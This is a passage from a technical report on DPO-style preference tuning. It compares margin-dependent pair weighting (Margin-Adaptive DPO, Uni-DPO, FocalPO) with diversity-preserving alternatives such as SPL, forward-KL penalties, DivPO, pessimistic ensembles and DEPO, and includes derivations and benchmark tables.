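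Setting a separate β for each pair is the obvious answer to the first objection, but it did worse than DPO when Wu and colleagues tried it. When 10% of the data had wide gaps, the win rate was 50.2% for DPO, 49.2% with a β per pair and 57.7% with a β per batch. At 40%, the win rates were 29.2%, 16.8% and 34.9% respectively. They found that a β per pair spread the margins further apart and magnified the effect of outliers.

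Another test by Wu and colleagues counts against the whole argument, although their paper calls close pairs the most informative. They ranked the pairs in each batch by gradient size and dropped a fifth of them, either those with the largest gradients, those with the smallest or some of both. Dropping those with the largest gradients improved the results and worked best of the three options. Under DPO's weight, these are mostly the pairs with the lowest margins, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many of them have flipped labels.

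### Taking the margin from a separate reward model

Margin-Adaptive DPO, Rho's own method, first trains an ordinary reward model on the preference pairs. It then gives each pair a fixed weight based on d, the difference between that model's rewards for the preferred and rejected responses, rather than on the tuned model's margin. Since the reward model no longer changes, the weights can't drift during training as a per-pair β did.

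The weight depends on a coefficient c, which is above 1 for small margins and below 1 for large ones:

c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + A · exp(λ(|d| − τ))), with A = (c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min).

The threshold τ separates small margins from large ones, and c is exactly 1 when |d| = τ. The constant λ sets how sharp the change is. The weight that multiplies the pair's DPO loss is

w = σ(c · d) / σ(d) if d > −τ, and w = 1 otherwise.

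To see what this does, take c_max = 4 and τ = 7, which Rho uses in a stress test, and c_min = 0 and λ = 1, which simplify one of the proofs.

| Reward-model margin d | Coefficient c | c · d | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (small) | 3.97 | 3.97 | 1.34 |
| 9 (large) | 0.17 | 1.55 | 0.83 |
| −1 | 3.97 | −3.97 | 0.07 |
| −3 | 3.79 | −11.4 | 0.0002 |
| −9 | not used | not used | 1 |

At the first update, Margin-Adaptive DPO weights the small-margin pair at 0.67 and the large-margin pair at 0.41, while DPO would weight both at 0.5. It therefore favours the close pair only mildly, much less than the steepness of c would imply.

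The rows with negative margins show most of the method's effect. A margin of 1 means that the reward model predicts 73% of raters will prefer one response. In a large dataset the other 27% would supply the opposite label, for which d is −1. The method raises the weight of the majority label by a third and cuts that of the minority label to 7% of its original value, which moves the best value of p from 0.73 to 0.98. It therefore amplifies a close preference mainly by reducing the weight of labels that contradict the reward model. This makes it more like FocalPO, which favours pairs that the model being trained already ranks correctly, than Rho's description suggests. Unlike FocalPO, it measures agreement with a separate reward model and leaves pairs at full weight when their labels contradict that model very strongly.

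That last exception is the cutoff at −τ. Without it, the formula would give a pair at d = −9 a weight of about 1,400, and training would become unstable. But the cutoff also removes most of the intended damping. Rho's stated best margin of c · d, which would be 1.55 for the large-margin pair, holds only if the formula also sets the weight of opposite labels. When the cutoff sets that weight to 1, the best margin is 8.8, and no choice of parameters can bring it more than 0.69 below the original 9. With only one label per pair, there is no finite best margin, because multiplying the DPO loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. The problem that IPO addresses therefore remains, and a smaller weight only slows the margin's growth.

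Rho tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using 97,712 pairs from the TL;DR dataset for which raters had recorded their confidence. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters. Gemini 3 Flash compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts for accuracy and concision. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The table gives the net win rate (wins minus losses) as a range over five decoding temperatures from 0 to 1. A higher temperature makes word choice more random, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable word.

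| Margin-Adaptive DPO against | Net win rate (points) |
|---|---|
| IPO | 64.8 to 68.0 |
| DPO | 30.9 to 35.0 |
| β-DPO | 2.2 to 11.3 |

With 1,000 posts, the standard error of a net win rate is at most about 3 points, so the smallest lead over β-DPO could be due to chance, but the largest probably isn't. Rho interprets the largest lead, which came at temperature 1, as a sign that the method better prevents degraded text. A narrower output distribution would have the same effect, because random sampling degrades text less when only a few continuations are probable. Rho reports no measure of diversity that could distinguish between the two explanations.

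The ablation suggests that the gain over DPO comes mainly from the treatment of small margins. Against the untuned model, DPO had a net win rate of 42 to 45 points. A version that only damped large margins reached 48 to 52, and a version that only changed the weights of small-margin pairs reached 80 to 83. The full method beat the small-margin version only at temperature 0, by 5.2 points in a direct comparison. Rho concludes that learning aggressively from close pairs matters most. However, the small-margin version also nearly deletes pairs with contradicting labels, and the ablation doesn't separate the effect of this from that of the extra weight on close pairs whose labels agree. Separating them would require a run that drops the contradicting pairs and leaves the others at weight 1.

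This result also depends on tuning. With β fixed at 0.1 and temperature at 0, the net win rate over the untuned model rose from about 39 points at c_max = 2 to 58.7 at c_max = 6. The higher figure is still about 20 points below what the small-margin version achieved in the ablation, so much of the result must depend on β or other settings.

To test the effect of mislabelling, Rho flipped the labels on 30% of the training pairs, all with large reward-model margins, and switched off the usual limit on gradient size. With that limit off, gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the cutoff but stayed about as stable as DPO's with it. Rho presents this as a test of stability under extreme conditions, and it measured only gradients, not the quality of the resulting summaries. Under the formula, a flipped pair at d = −9 has a weight of 1 and a correctly labelled pair at d = 9 has 0.83, so the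 cutoff prevents a breakdown but doesn't stop the model from learning the errors. Rho also acknowledges that one task and one model family can't show whether the gains would carry over elsewhere.

### Combining difficulty with quality

*Uni-DPO* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first called Omni-DPO and presented at ICLR 2026) gives each pair one weight for how clearly one response is better and another for how well the model has learned the pair, then multiplies the DPO loss by both. The other methods tend to merge these two measures, but Peng, Wang and colleagues found that they often diverge, because the model may already fit a clear pair well or still fit it poorly.

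The quality weight is σ(η · (S⁺ − S⁻)), where S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores a human, a strong language model or a reward model gave the two responses. With η = 0.7, a score gap of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.59 and a gap of 4 gives 0.94. Margin-Adaptive DPO uses the same kind of signal but gives less weight to pairs with a large gap. Wu and colleagues likewise call these pairs low in quality, while Peng and colleagues call them high in quality. The disagreement arises partly because a large gap makes the label more trustworthy but can also make the comparison too easy to be worth learning from.

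The performance weight covers the second possibility. It is

(1 − σ(v − τ_ref))^γ,

where v is the length-adjusted margin that SimPO uses. This weight therefore follows an adjusted version of the raw order and not u. The threshold τ_ref is the same for all pairs. With γ = 3, the value Peng and colleagues use, and τ_ref = 0.8, a pair at v = −1 gets 0.63 and a pair at v = 2 gets 0.01. A third component raises the likelihood of a highly scored preferred response whenever the tuned model has become less likely to produce it than the reference model was.

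The results below are for Llama-3-8B Base, which had only supervised fine-tuning before preference tuning, and Llama-3-8B Instruct. "LC" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Base, LC | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, LC | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.5 | 15.9 | 43.7 | 32.6 |
| SimPO | 19.4 | 23.4 | 44.7 | 33.8 |
| Uni-DPO | 23.8 | 23.9 | 47.2 | 37.3 |
| without quality weight | 19.7 | 22.8 | 44.7 | 36.1 |
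| without performance weight | 22.1 | 21.4 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| without length adjustment | 5.2 | 2.7 | 47.0 | 38.4 |
| without extra likelihood term | 22.4 | 23.3 | 46.2 | 37.6 |

Uni-DPO also led on mathematics. On average over eight benchmarks, a 7B Qwen2.5-Math model scored 51.6 after DPO, 53.7 after SimPO and 56.8 after Uni-DPO, and a 1.5B model scored 42.1, 45.7 and 49.5 respectively. Uni-DPO didn't lead on every test, though. For example, Llama-3 Base scored 38.1 with Uni-DPO and 40.5 with DPO on a strict test of following instructions.

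Removing the performance weight lowers scores in the table by 0.3 to 3.0 points. These drops are consistent with a real benefit from concentrating on poorly fitted pairs, but they are not much larger than the noise expected from a few hundred prompts. On the Base model, the length adjustment matters far more, and without it the model performs no better than before preference tuning. Peng and colleagues also show loss curves with overfitting that mostly disappears when the performance weight is added.

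Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the factor (1 − p)^γ made DPO worse. This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding of Peng and colleagues, who tried that factor first and abandoned it when training became unstable. Their explanation is that the factor pushes the model to widen the gap on every pair beyond the reference model's gap, even where that gap was already wide. The version that worked uses a fixed threshold instead.

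The quality weight probably helps as well. A weight that favours poorly fitted pairs will also favour mislabelled and ambiguous ones, and the quality weight reduces their influence. But it can't fully explain the improvement over DPO, because it never falls below one half when the preferred response has the higher score, and the version without it still beats DPO in all four columns. The threshold, the length adjustment and the extra likelihood term could also contribute, and no run in the ablation adds only the performance weight to plain DPO. In *DynamicFocalPO*, a later variant of FocalPO, Zhou, Chen and colleagues start by focusing on correctly ranked pairs and shift the focus as training proceeds.

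## The case for protecting diversity through the penalty, the data or new samples

Suppose a prompt has five good answers and the preference data contain only two of them. Weighting that pair can change how strongly training pushes the two apart, but it can't supply the other three. It also doesn't make the objective reward variety, because the DPO loss on a pair doesn't depend on how the model spreads its remaining probability. FocalPO and Uni-DPO differ in which pairs they weight most, but this objection applies to both. A weight can still affect diversity indirectly, and in some cases it has the same effect as changing β. The alternatives to weighting are to change the penalty for leaving the reference model, to choose pairs with diversity in mind, or to collect new responses.

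### One coefficient with two jobs

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55% of the votes, education and training 20%, a universal basic income 15%, and lower taxes on the wealthy 10%. If the reference model gives the four answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the best model under DPO picks the minimum wage 99.996% of the time. This is because DPO raises the raters' preferences to the power 1/β, as in the two-response case, and 1/β here is 10.

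They trace this to the penalty, which contains two separate terms:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is large when the tuned model produces responses that are improbable under the reference model. The entropy H(π) is large when the tuned model spreads its probability widely. Since β multiplies both, a small β that lets the model depart from the reference model also weakens the incentive to spread. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the entropy its own coefficient α and maximises

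expected reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref).

The loss on a pair becomes

−log σ( α log(π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)) − β log(π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ),

which is the DPO loss when α = β. The table gives the probability of the majority response under the best model when 80% of raters prefer it and only two responses exist.

| Setting | Reference model even | Reference model favours the minority response 9 to 1 |
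|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 80% | 31% |
| SPL, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| SPL, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 80% | 76% |

With an even reference model, DPO at β = 1 matches the raters as well as SPL does. The second coefficient matters when the reference model is biased the wrong way, because SPL can then override most of that bias without amplifying the majority preference.

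SPL's best model is DPO's best model with every response's probability raised to the power β/α and rescaled. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole responses. At a ratio of 2, a response that was 100 times as likely as another becomes 10 times as likely. The order of responses by probability never changes, so SPL can flatten a distribution but can't make a rare good response more likely than a common poor one. The usual decoding temperature flattens each token's distribution separately, and at values only slightly above 1 it starts to produce strings that aren't words.

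Slocum and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's dialogues and drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three diversity measures against each of three quality measures. Raising SPL's α gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's decoding temperature in all nine plots, and in six it also beat sampling rules that exclude improbable tokens. Quality still fell at high α. One possible reason is that raters in these dialogues disagree 37% of the time, and much of that may be random error. If so, exaggerating the majority's preference removes noise as a vote would, and SPL reintroduces it.

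On mathematics, SPL's benefit depended on difficulty. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard school problems with 128 attempts each, SPL beat DPO by 10% and matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84 attempts. The arithmetic of repeated attempts explains this difference, because if each attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Raising q from 0.5% to 1% lifts success within 128 attempts from 47% to 72%. Lowering q from 50% to 40% makes no visible difference over 128 attempts, but it lowers the success rate by ten points when the user wants a single answer. SPL therefore suits people who can sample many answers and check them.

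Changing the penalty also changes which pairs influence training most. Under DPO every margin starts at zero, but under SPL it starts at (α − β) · log(π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)). If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 units higher than the preferred one, then α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 give a starting margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.5 under DPO. From the first update, SPL therefore gives more weight to pairs where the rejected response has the higher log-probability, without an explicit weighting term.

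It is doubtful that the KL penalty itself causes the loss of diversity. Without a penalty, the model with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty counteracts. The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability. SPL's formula is consistent with this explanation, because it strengthens the entropy term already in the KL penalty. A more precise criticism is that DPO ties this entropy term to the term that keeps the model close to the reference model.

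A larger β might then be enough, provided the reference model is good. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity declines continuously without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserves diversity when the starting model is reasonably capable but somewhat lowers training accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) suggests that the loss in performance can vary greatly between tasks. With the strongest penalty it tested on a small Qwen model, diversity on a task called PantryPlan was 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, a mathematics task, the model solved only 20.7% with the same penalty, compared with 81.6% for a method that replays verified solutions. Both papers study reinforcement learning, so the figures may not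 carry over to offline tuning.

### Other measures of distance from the reference model

DPO's penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the tuned model's responses. A response that the tuned model no longer produces drops out of the average, so losing it adds little to the penalty. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses, so it grows without limit as the tuned model's probability for any of them approaches zero. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derives a DPO loss for forward KL and for several divergences that lie between the two.

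Replacing DPO's reverse KL penalty with forward KL changes the implicit reward from β log(π/π_ref) to −β · π_ref/π. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, and 80% of raters prefer one of them. At β = 0.1, the best model under forward KL gives the less popular response a probability of 3.5%, compared with 0.0001% under DPO.

The extra coverage usually reduces accuracy. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises Wang and colleagues as finding that reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the worst diversity, while forward KL gave the best diversity but lost accuracy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between precision and coverage. Evidence on which form of KL to use is mixed in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that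 forward KL kept several styles of solution where reverse KL left one, and that models trained with reverse KL or no penalty solved fewer problems over repeated attempts. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept more randomness than was useful for the task. Karouzos and colleagues list forward KL among the changes that seem necessary to prevent collapse, but a designer would still need to know whether variety is useful for the task.

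The forward-KL loss also has a weakness in offline tuning. Training can reduce the loss on a correctly ranked pair by moving probability from both responses to text outside the data. This is because halving the probabilities of both responses doubles the forward-KL margin, whereas DPO's margin stays the same.

### Choosing rare responses as the preferred ones

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the ordinary DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are chosen. For each prompt, the model generates a pool of responses and a reward model scores them. DivPO sets a threshold ρ, a percentage of the range of scores. If the scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and ρ is 30%, responses above 0.17 can be preferred and those below 0.13 can be rejected. DivPO pairs the most unusual response in the high-scoring group with the least unusual in the low-scoring group, whereas the usual practice is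 to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. A response counts as unusual if it has a low probability under the model, if it contains words that are rare in the pool, or if another language model judges it to be unusual.

This can make a rare good response more likely than a common poor one, which SPL can't do. It also discourages repetition directly, because the rejected response is typical of what the model already writes.

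Lanchantin and colleagues first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The untuned model gave the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. Over 10,000 attempts, they measured diversity as the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs. The DivPO rows use word rarity as the criterion.

| Training | Average diversity (%) | Valid outputs (%) |
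|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 45.5 |
| DPO, pairs prepared in advance | 20.4 | 99.3 |
| DivPO, pairs prepared in advance | 45.0 | 98.7 |
| DPO, new pairs during training | 8.5 | 100.0 |
| DivPO, new pairs during training | 54.1 | 99.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points between the last two rows. DivPO produced more than six times as many different values. Sampling during training helped DivPO but made DPO's collapse worse, because a model that repeats itself then trains on its own repetitions. DivPO achieved most of its gain over the untuned model without this sampling.

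The task is easy for the method. All valid outputs earned the same reward, so most pairs trained the model to prefer rare names, cities and jobs, and training and testing used the same single prompt. The untuned model's diversity score is also somewhat inflated, because fewer than half of its outputs were valid and the share of different values tends to be higher in smaller samples.

In a second test, the models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO was 74.6% more diverse than DPO, and its reward-model score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, with "witness" appearing 11 times. DivPO's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average score. DivPO's diversity advantage shrank when the untuned model wrote full paragraphs from these keywords. Paragraphs written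 from DivPO's keywords had 15% more different words than those from DPO's, but only 6% more than those from the untuned model's own keywords.

### Caution about responses the data barely cover

Preserving variety is useful only if the additional responses are good, and offline data can't show this for responses that rarely appear in it. DPO treats its implicit reward as exact, although each estimate is based on a limited number of comparisons. Some estimates will be too high by chance, and a model trained to maximise the estimated reward will favour the responses that received them. This is over-optimisation, in which the training loss keeps improving while the responses get worse. A margin-dependent weight can't detect it, because two pairs with the same margin get the same weight even if one margin is based on four comparisons and the other on hundreds.

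Pessimism means deliberately underrating uncertain responses. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply it by splitting the data into separate parts and training a small set of added parameters on each, using a DPO loss with a shifted margin. In the theoretical version, the shift replaces a response's share of wins, w/n, with w/(n + 2). Three wins in four comparisons then count as 50% instead of 75%, while 75 wins in 100 count as 74%.

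The second step combines the resulting models. Apart from a correction for each prompt, a response's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If three models give one response probabilities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25, the method uses 0.25. If they give another 0.40, 0.05 and 0.02, it uses 0.02, even though one model ranked that response highest.

The guarantee concerns how well the data must cover good responses. For a model π* that one hopes to match, the relevant quantity is the average over prompts of

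C* = Σ_y π*(y|x)² / π_data(y|x),

where π_data is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. If π* always gives an answer that makes up 10% of the data, C* is 10. If that answer makes up one response in a million, C* is a million. Known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest such value over all possible models, so one barely covered response can ruin them. Barla and colleagues prove that their method's shortfall against π* depends only on the coverage of π* itself and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Two earlier methods with comparable guarantees need to know π_data, at least approximately. That is often impossible, because datasets such as UltraFeedback include responses from proprietary models.

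The proof assumes Bradley-Terry labels, bounded rewards and a finite list of prompts and responses, each of which the method learns about separately. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ answers of 20 tokens, so the bound's numerical value is useless for real language models. The bound is still useful for showing which kind of coverage matters.

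In experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes over the data and then dropped sharply, while the combined models levelled off. At their best points, the combined models won 76.1% of comparisons on a Llama model and 87.2% on Mistral-7B, against 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of the two earlier methods. However, every answer requires running several models, and the method doesn't produce a single model that could be trained further. The win rates measure quality, not diversity, which the method may well reduce. Pessimism prevents probability from drifting to untested text, but taking the lowest estimate also removes responses that only one part of the data supports.

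### Sampling where comparisons are scarce

If evidence is missing, one can collect more. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DEPO, a method that trains in rounds. In each round, the current model generates two responses to a prompt, a judge labels them, and the method updates the model with the DPO loss plus an exploration bonus. The bonus is larger for responses unlike those in earlier comparisons.

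To measure this, DEPO represents each pair by a vector ψ, the difference between the two responses' average internal activations. The bonus is proportional to √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), where the matrix V accumulates the vectors of past pairs. If V starts at 1 in every direction and past pairs have covered one direction 99 times and another never, a pair in the new direction gets ten times the bonus of a pair in the familiar one. Pessimism lowers the value of a response when evidence is scarce, whereas DEPO raises it. Both can be sensible, because DEPO can obtain a label that exposes a bad guess and offline tuning has no way to collect one.

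Zhang and colleagues prove that the total shortfall in win probability over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. They assume Bradley-Terry labels, a finite set of candidate reward functions and a reward that is linear in the features ψ. They give a second bound for data that cover all directions, which replaces a factor of d√T with √(dT/g), where d is the number of dimensions and g is the minimum coverage of any direction. But they limit ψ to a length of 1, which means g can't exceed 1/d, so the second factor is never smaller than the first.

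After three rounds, DEPO won 41.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1% for repeated DPO and 40.1% for the best earlier method with an exploration bonus. DEPO solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty programming problems, and repeated DPO solved 14.5%. The comparisons DEPO trained on were also more varied, with the ten main directions accounting for 59% of the variation instead of 69%. This measures variety in the training data, not in the tuned model's answers.

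It's unclear how much of the gain comes from favouring under-covered responses. In the implemented objective, the bonus is inside a logistic function, whose slope is greatest at zero, and a typical bonus is only 0.02. For a response whose probability hasn't yet changed, a tenfold increase in the bonus weakens the training push on that response by about 1%.

New samples aren't always the better source either. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared existing UltraFeedback responses with responses from the model being tuned, labelling both with the same preference model. The table shows the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in points.

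| Starting model | Existing responses | Model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, before preference tuning | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, after tuning on existing responses | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

They explain the pattern by proposing that training has two stages. At first the model knows little about the preferences and needs diverse candidates to learn what good responses look like. Later it needs high-quality candidates, which its own samples can provide. To separate the effect of diversity from that of who wrote the responses, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better but less varied than UltraFeedback's. Training on these from the start added 5.4 points, less than half of UltraFeedback's gain. Training on them after a first round on UltraFeedback added 8.6 points, nearly three times the gain from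 a second round on UltraFeedback.

Sun and colleagues test which stage a model is in by using the preference model to compare existing responses with the model's own. If the existing responses win more often, the model is in the first stage. This test measures quality rather than diversity, and it made one wrong prediction for Zephyr. The case for diversity therefore rests mainly on the Llama-3 comparison, in which the two datasets may also differ in other ways. Sun and colleagues measure the benefit of varied data in win rates, which show whether answers improve but leave open whether they become more varied.

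### The reply from users of weights

Supporters of weights can accept all this and still object that some alternatives take much more work. For the keyword task, DivPO needed 100 responses to each of 5,000 titles and a reward model to score them. DEPO needs new labels in every round. FocalPO's factor needs only p, which the DPO loss already computes, and it works on an old dataset when nobody can collect more responses. SPL and the other divergences require almost as little, so this objection applies most strongly to methods that need new data.

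Weights can also be combined with these methods. DivPO keeps the DPO loss, so any weight can be applied to it, but some combinations work against each other. WPO gives improbable responses less weight, which would partly cancel DivPO's preference for rare ones. If FocalPO's factor were added to SPL, it would reduce the weight of pairs in the wrong raw order from the first update, while SPL's margin favours those same pairs.

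## How a margin-dependent weight changes the output distribution

When raters disagree about a pair, a dataset that records every vote contains both labels. The two labels push the margin in opposite directions, and training settles where they balance. A margin-dependent weight can strengthen one push relative to the other, which moves the balance point and changes how often the model produces each response. Weighting by the factor p^γ has the same effect as lowering β. The derivation below is original to this report, though parts of it match known results about classifier losses.

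### Where opposing labels balance

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and a share q of raters prefers A. Let u be the margin of A over B, and let p = σ(u). Assume training can move u freely, without affecting any other pair, and continues until u stops changing.

A label that prefers A has DPO's usual weight, 1 − p. A label that prefers B reverses the roles of the two responses, so its margin is −u, its preference probability is 1 − p and its weight is p. The pulls balance when

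q · (1 − p) = (1 − q) · p,

which confirms that DPO's best p equals q. In terms of the margin, u = logit(q), where logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). If 70% of raters prefer A, DPO settles at u = 0.85.

Now multiply each weight by a detached factor, the label's own preference probability raised to the power γ. This is p^γ for labels that prefer A and (1 − p)^γ for labels that prefer B. The balance becomes

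q · p^γ · (1 − p) = (1 − q) · (1 − p)^γ · p,

and solving for the margin gives, for γ below 1,

u = logit(q) / (1 − γ).

The margin u ends up larger than under DPO. Once the model favours A, it ranks pairs labelled for B incorrectly, so those pairs lose more of their weight than pairs labelled for A. The margin then has to rise further before the opposing gradients balance.

At γ = 1, both labels have the weight p(1 − p), so the larger group outweighs the smaller at every value of u. The margin therefore grows without limit, although more and more slowly, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. When γ is above 1, the outcome also depends on where the margin starts. With γ = 2 and q = 0.7, u rises without limit if it is above −0.85 and falls without limit if it is below. Tuning starts at u = 0, so u should rise, but updates on other pairs could first push it below the threshold.

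The opposite factor, a detached (1 − p)^γ, reduces the weight of labels that the model already agrees with. The same steps give

u = logit(q) / (1 + γ),

so the margin settles closer to zero than under DPO.

Both results follow from a general rule. If w(u) is any detached factor, the balance point satisfies

u = logit(q) + log( w(u) / w(−u) ).

The balance depends only on the ratio of the factor at u to the factor at −u. A factor that favours close pairs but is symmetric around zero, such as p(1 − p), leaves the balance at DPO's value. The final preference becomes stronger or weaker than DPO's only if the factor differs between pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly by the same margin.

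### The equivalent change in β

The definition of u links the balance point to the model's outputs:

log( π(A)/π(B) ) = log( π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) ) + u/β.

With the factor p^γ, the last term becomes logit(q) / (β(1 − γ)). DPO with a temperature of β(1 − γ) produces exactly the same term. At β = 0.1, a γ of 0.05 is equivalent to lowering β to 0.095, and a γ of 0.5 is equivalent to lowering it to 0.05. The factor (1 − p)^γ is equivalent to raising β to β(1 + γ), which doubles it when γ = 1.

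This extends to any number of responses if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data compare all the responses with one another. Every margin is then a difference between two rewards, and dividing all the margins by 1 − γ keeps them consistent. In the survey on income inequality by Slocum and colleagues, the four answers have vote shares of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. With an even reference model, β = 1 and rewards that match these shares, DPO reproduces them, while a detached p^γ with γ = 0.5 gives 81%, 11%, 6% and 3%. If the data compare only some of the responses, the balance fixes the ratios among those and leaves the other ratios undetermined, as with IPO.

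Classification researchers already knew the underlying result. Weighting by the detached factor p^γ gives the same gradient as the loss (1 − p^γ)/γ, which they call the α-loss, with α = 1/(1 − γ). Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019) show in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* that the average α-loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true label probabilities raised to the power α and rescaled to sum to 1. For two labels, this is the balance point above. They suggest values of α above 1 for ignoring label noise and values below 1 for learning a rare class. In preference data, the loss treats minority views and labelling errors the same way, so sharpening restores the true preference if the minority labels are mistakes but suppresses a real difference of opinion if they aren't.

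*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) also notes that classification losses of this kind are not convex in the margin, which makes training harder on complex datasets. For p^γ, the combined weight p^γ(1 − p) peaks at u = log γ, which is −3.0 for γ = 0.05 and −0.7 for γ = 0.5. Below the peak, pairs get less weight the worse the model ranks them.

Two published methods use weights of this form. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO (distributionally robust DPO). *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its gradient, which multiplies DPO's weight by p^(1/β′) and divides by the average of that factor over the data, where β′ is a temperature separate from DPO's β. The division affects both labels equally, so the balance point is the same as for γ = 1/β′. A β′ of 20 corresponds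 to γ = 0.05, and when β′ is 1 or less there is no finite balance point.

Wang and colleagues train a model on its own answers to questions without known solutions, and treat the most common answer as correct. Where the vote is close, they use a smaller β′, which they describe as making the updates more conservative. The updates are conservative in that they favour pairs that agree with the model. But "conservative" also commonly means staying close to the reference model, and if a pair has labels on both sides, a smaller β′ moves the model further from it.

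The second method reaches γ = 1. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose symmetric losses, for which the loss at u and the loss at −u add up to a constant. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1 − p, whose gradient weight is p(1 − p). They prove that, under their model of label errors, wrong labels don't change which reward function minimises a symmetric loss, provided fewer than half the labels are wrong. They also prove that a reward function that orders all responses correctly is enough for the tuned model to improve on the reference model. Both guarantees concern only the order of responses, so a model can satisfy them whether it produces the better response 70% of the time or almost always. With the sigmoid loss, a free margin leads the model to produce the better response almost always.

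### FocalPO differentiates its weight

FocalPO doesn't detach p^γ, so its gradient contains the additional factor 1 + γ log p. The balance condition becomes

q · p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ log p) = (1 − q) · (1 − p)^γ · p · (1 + γ log(1 − p)).

For small γ, the ratio of the two new factors is about e^(γu), the same as the ratio of the original ones. The shift therefore doubles, and the loss has a local minimum near

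u = logit(q) / (1 − 2γ).

FocalPO at γ = 0.05 is roughly equivalent to lowering β by 10%, or to using a detached weight at γ = 0.1, so whether the weight is detached matters about as much as doubling γ.

The minimum is only local. As p approaches 1, labels for A cost nothing. Labels for B have a loss of −log(1 − p), which grows without limit, but the factor (1 − p)^γ shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. The total loss therefore tends to zero when the model becomes certain, and by symmetry this is true whichever response it is certain about. At γ = 0.05 a high barrier separates the local minimum from certainty. The margin would have to pass about 20, where the model gives B's label a probability of two in a billion, so ordinary training is unlikely to cross it. (The value of 0.82 given earlier for an 80% majority is a local minimum of this kind.)

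The barrier shrinks as γ grows. With q = 0.7, the local minimum is at p = 0.82 for γ = 0.2 and disappears when γ is slightly above 0.25. At γ = 0.5, the margin grows without limit from its starting value of zero, whereas a detached weight of the same strength still has a balance point. If the margin fell below about −1.4, it would instead keep falling, and the model would approach certainty in favour of B, the response that 70% of raters reject.

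The original focal loss, with the factor (1 − p)^γ, is much better behaved. In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove that its minimum always ranks the most probable class first but doesn't reproduce that class's probability. The predicted probability of the top class is too low whenever it lies between 0.5 and 1. With two responses, the loss therefore makes the learned preference weaker than the true one if preferences are neither unanimous nor evenly split.

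### Two responses, with 70% preferring one

The table applies these results to a single pair with q = 0.7. A and B are the only possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. Entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the model always gives the same one.

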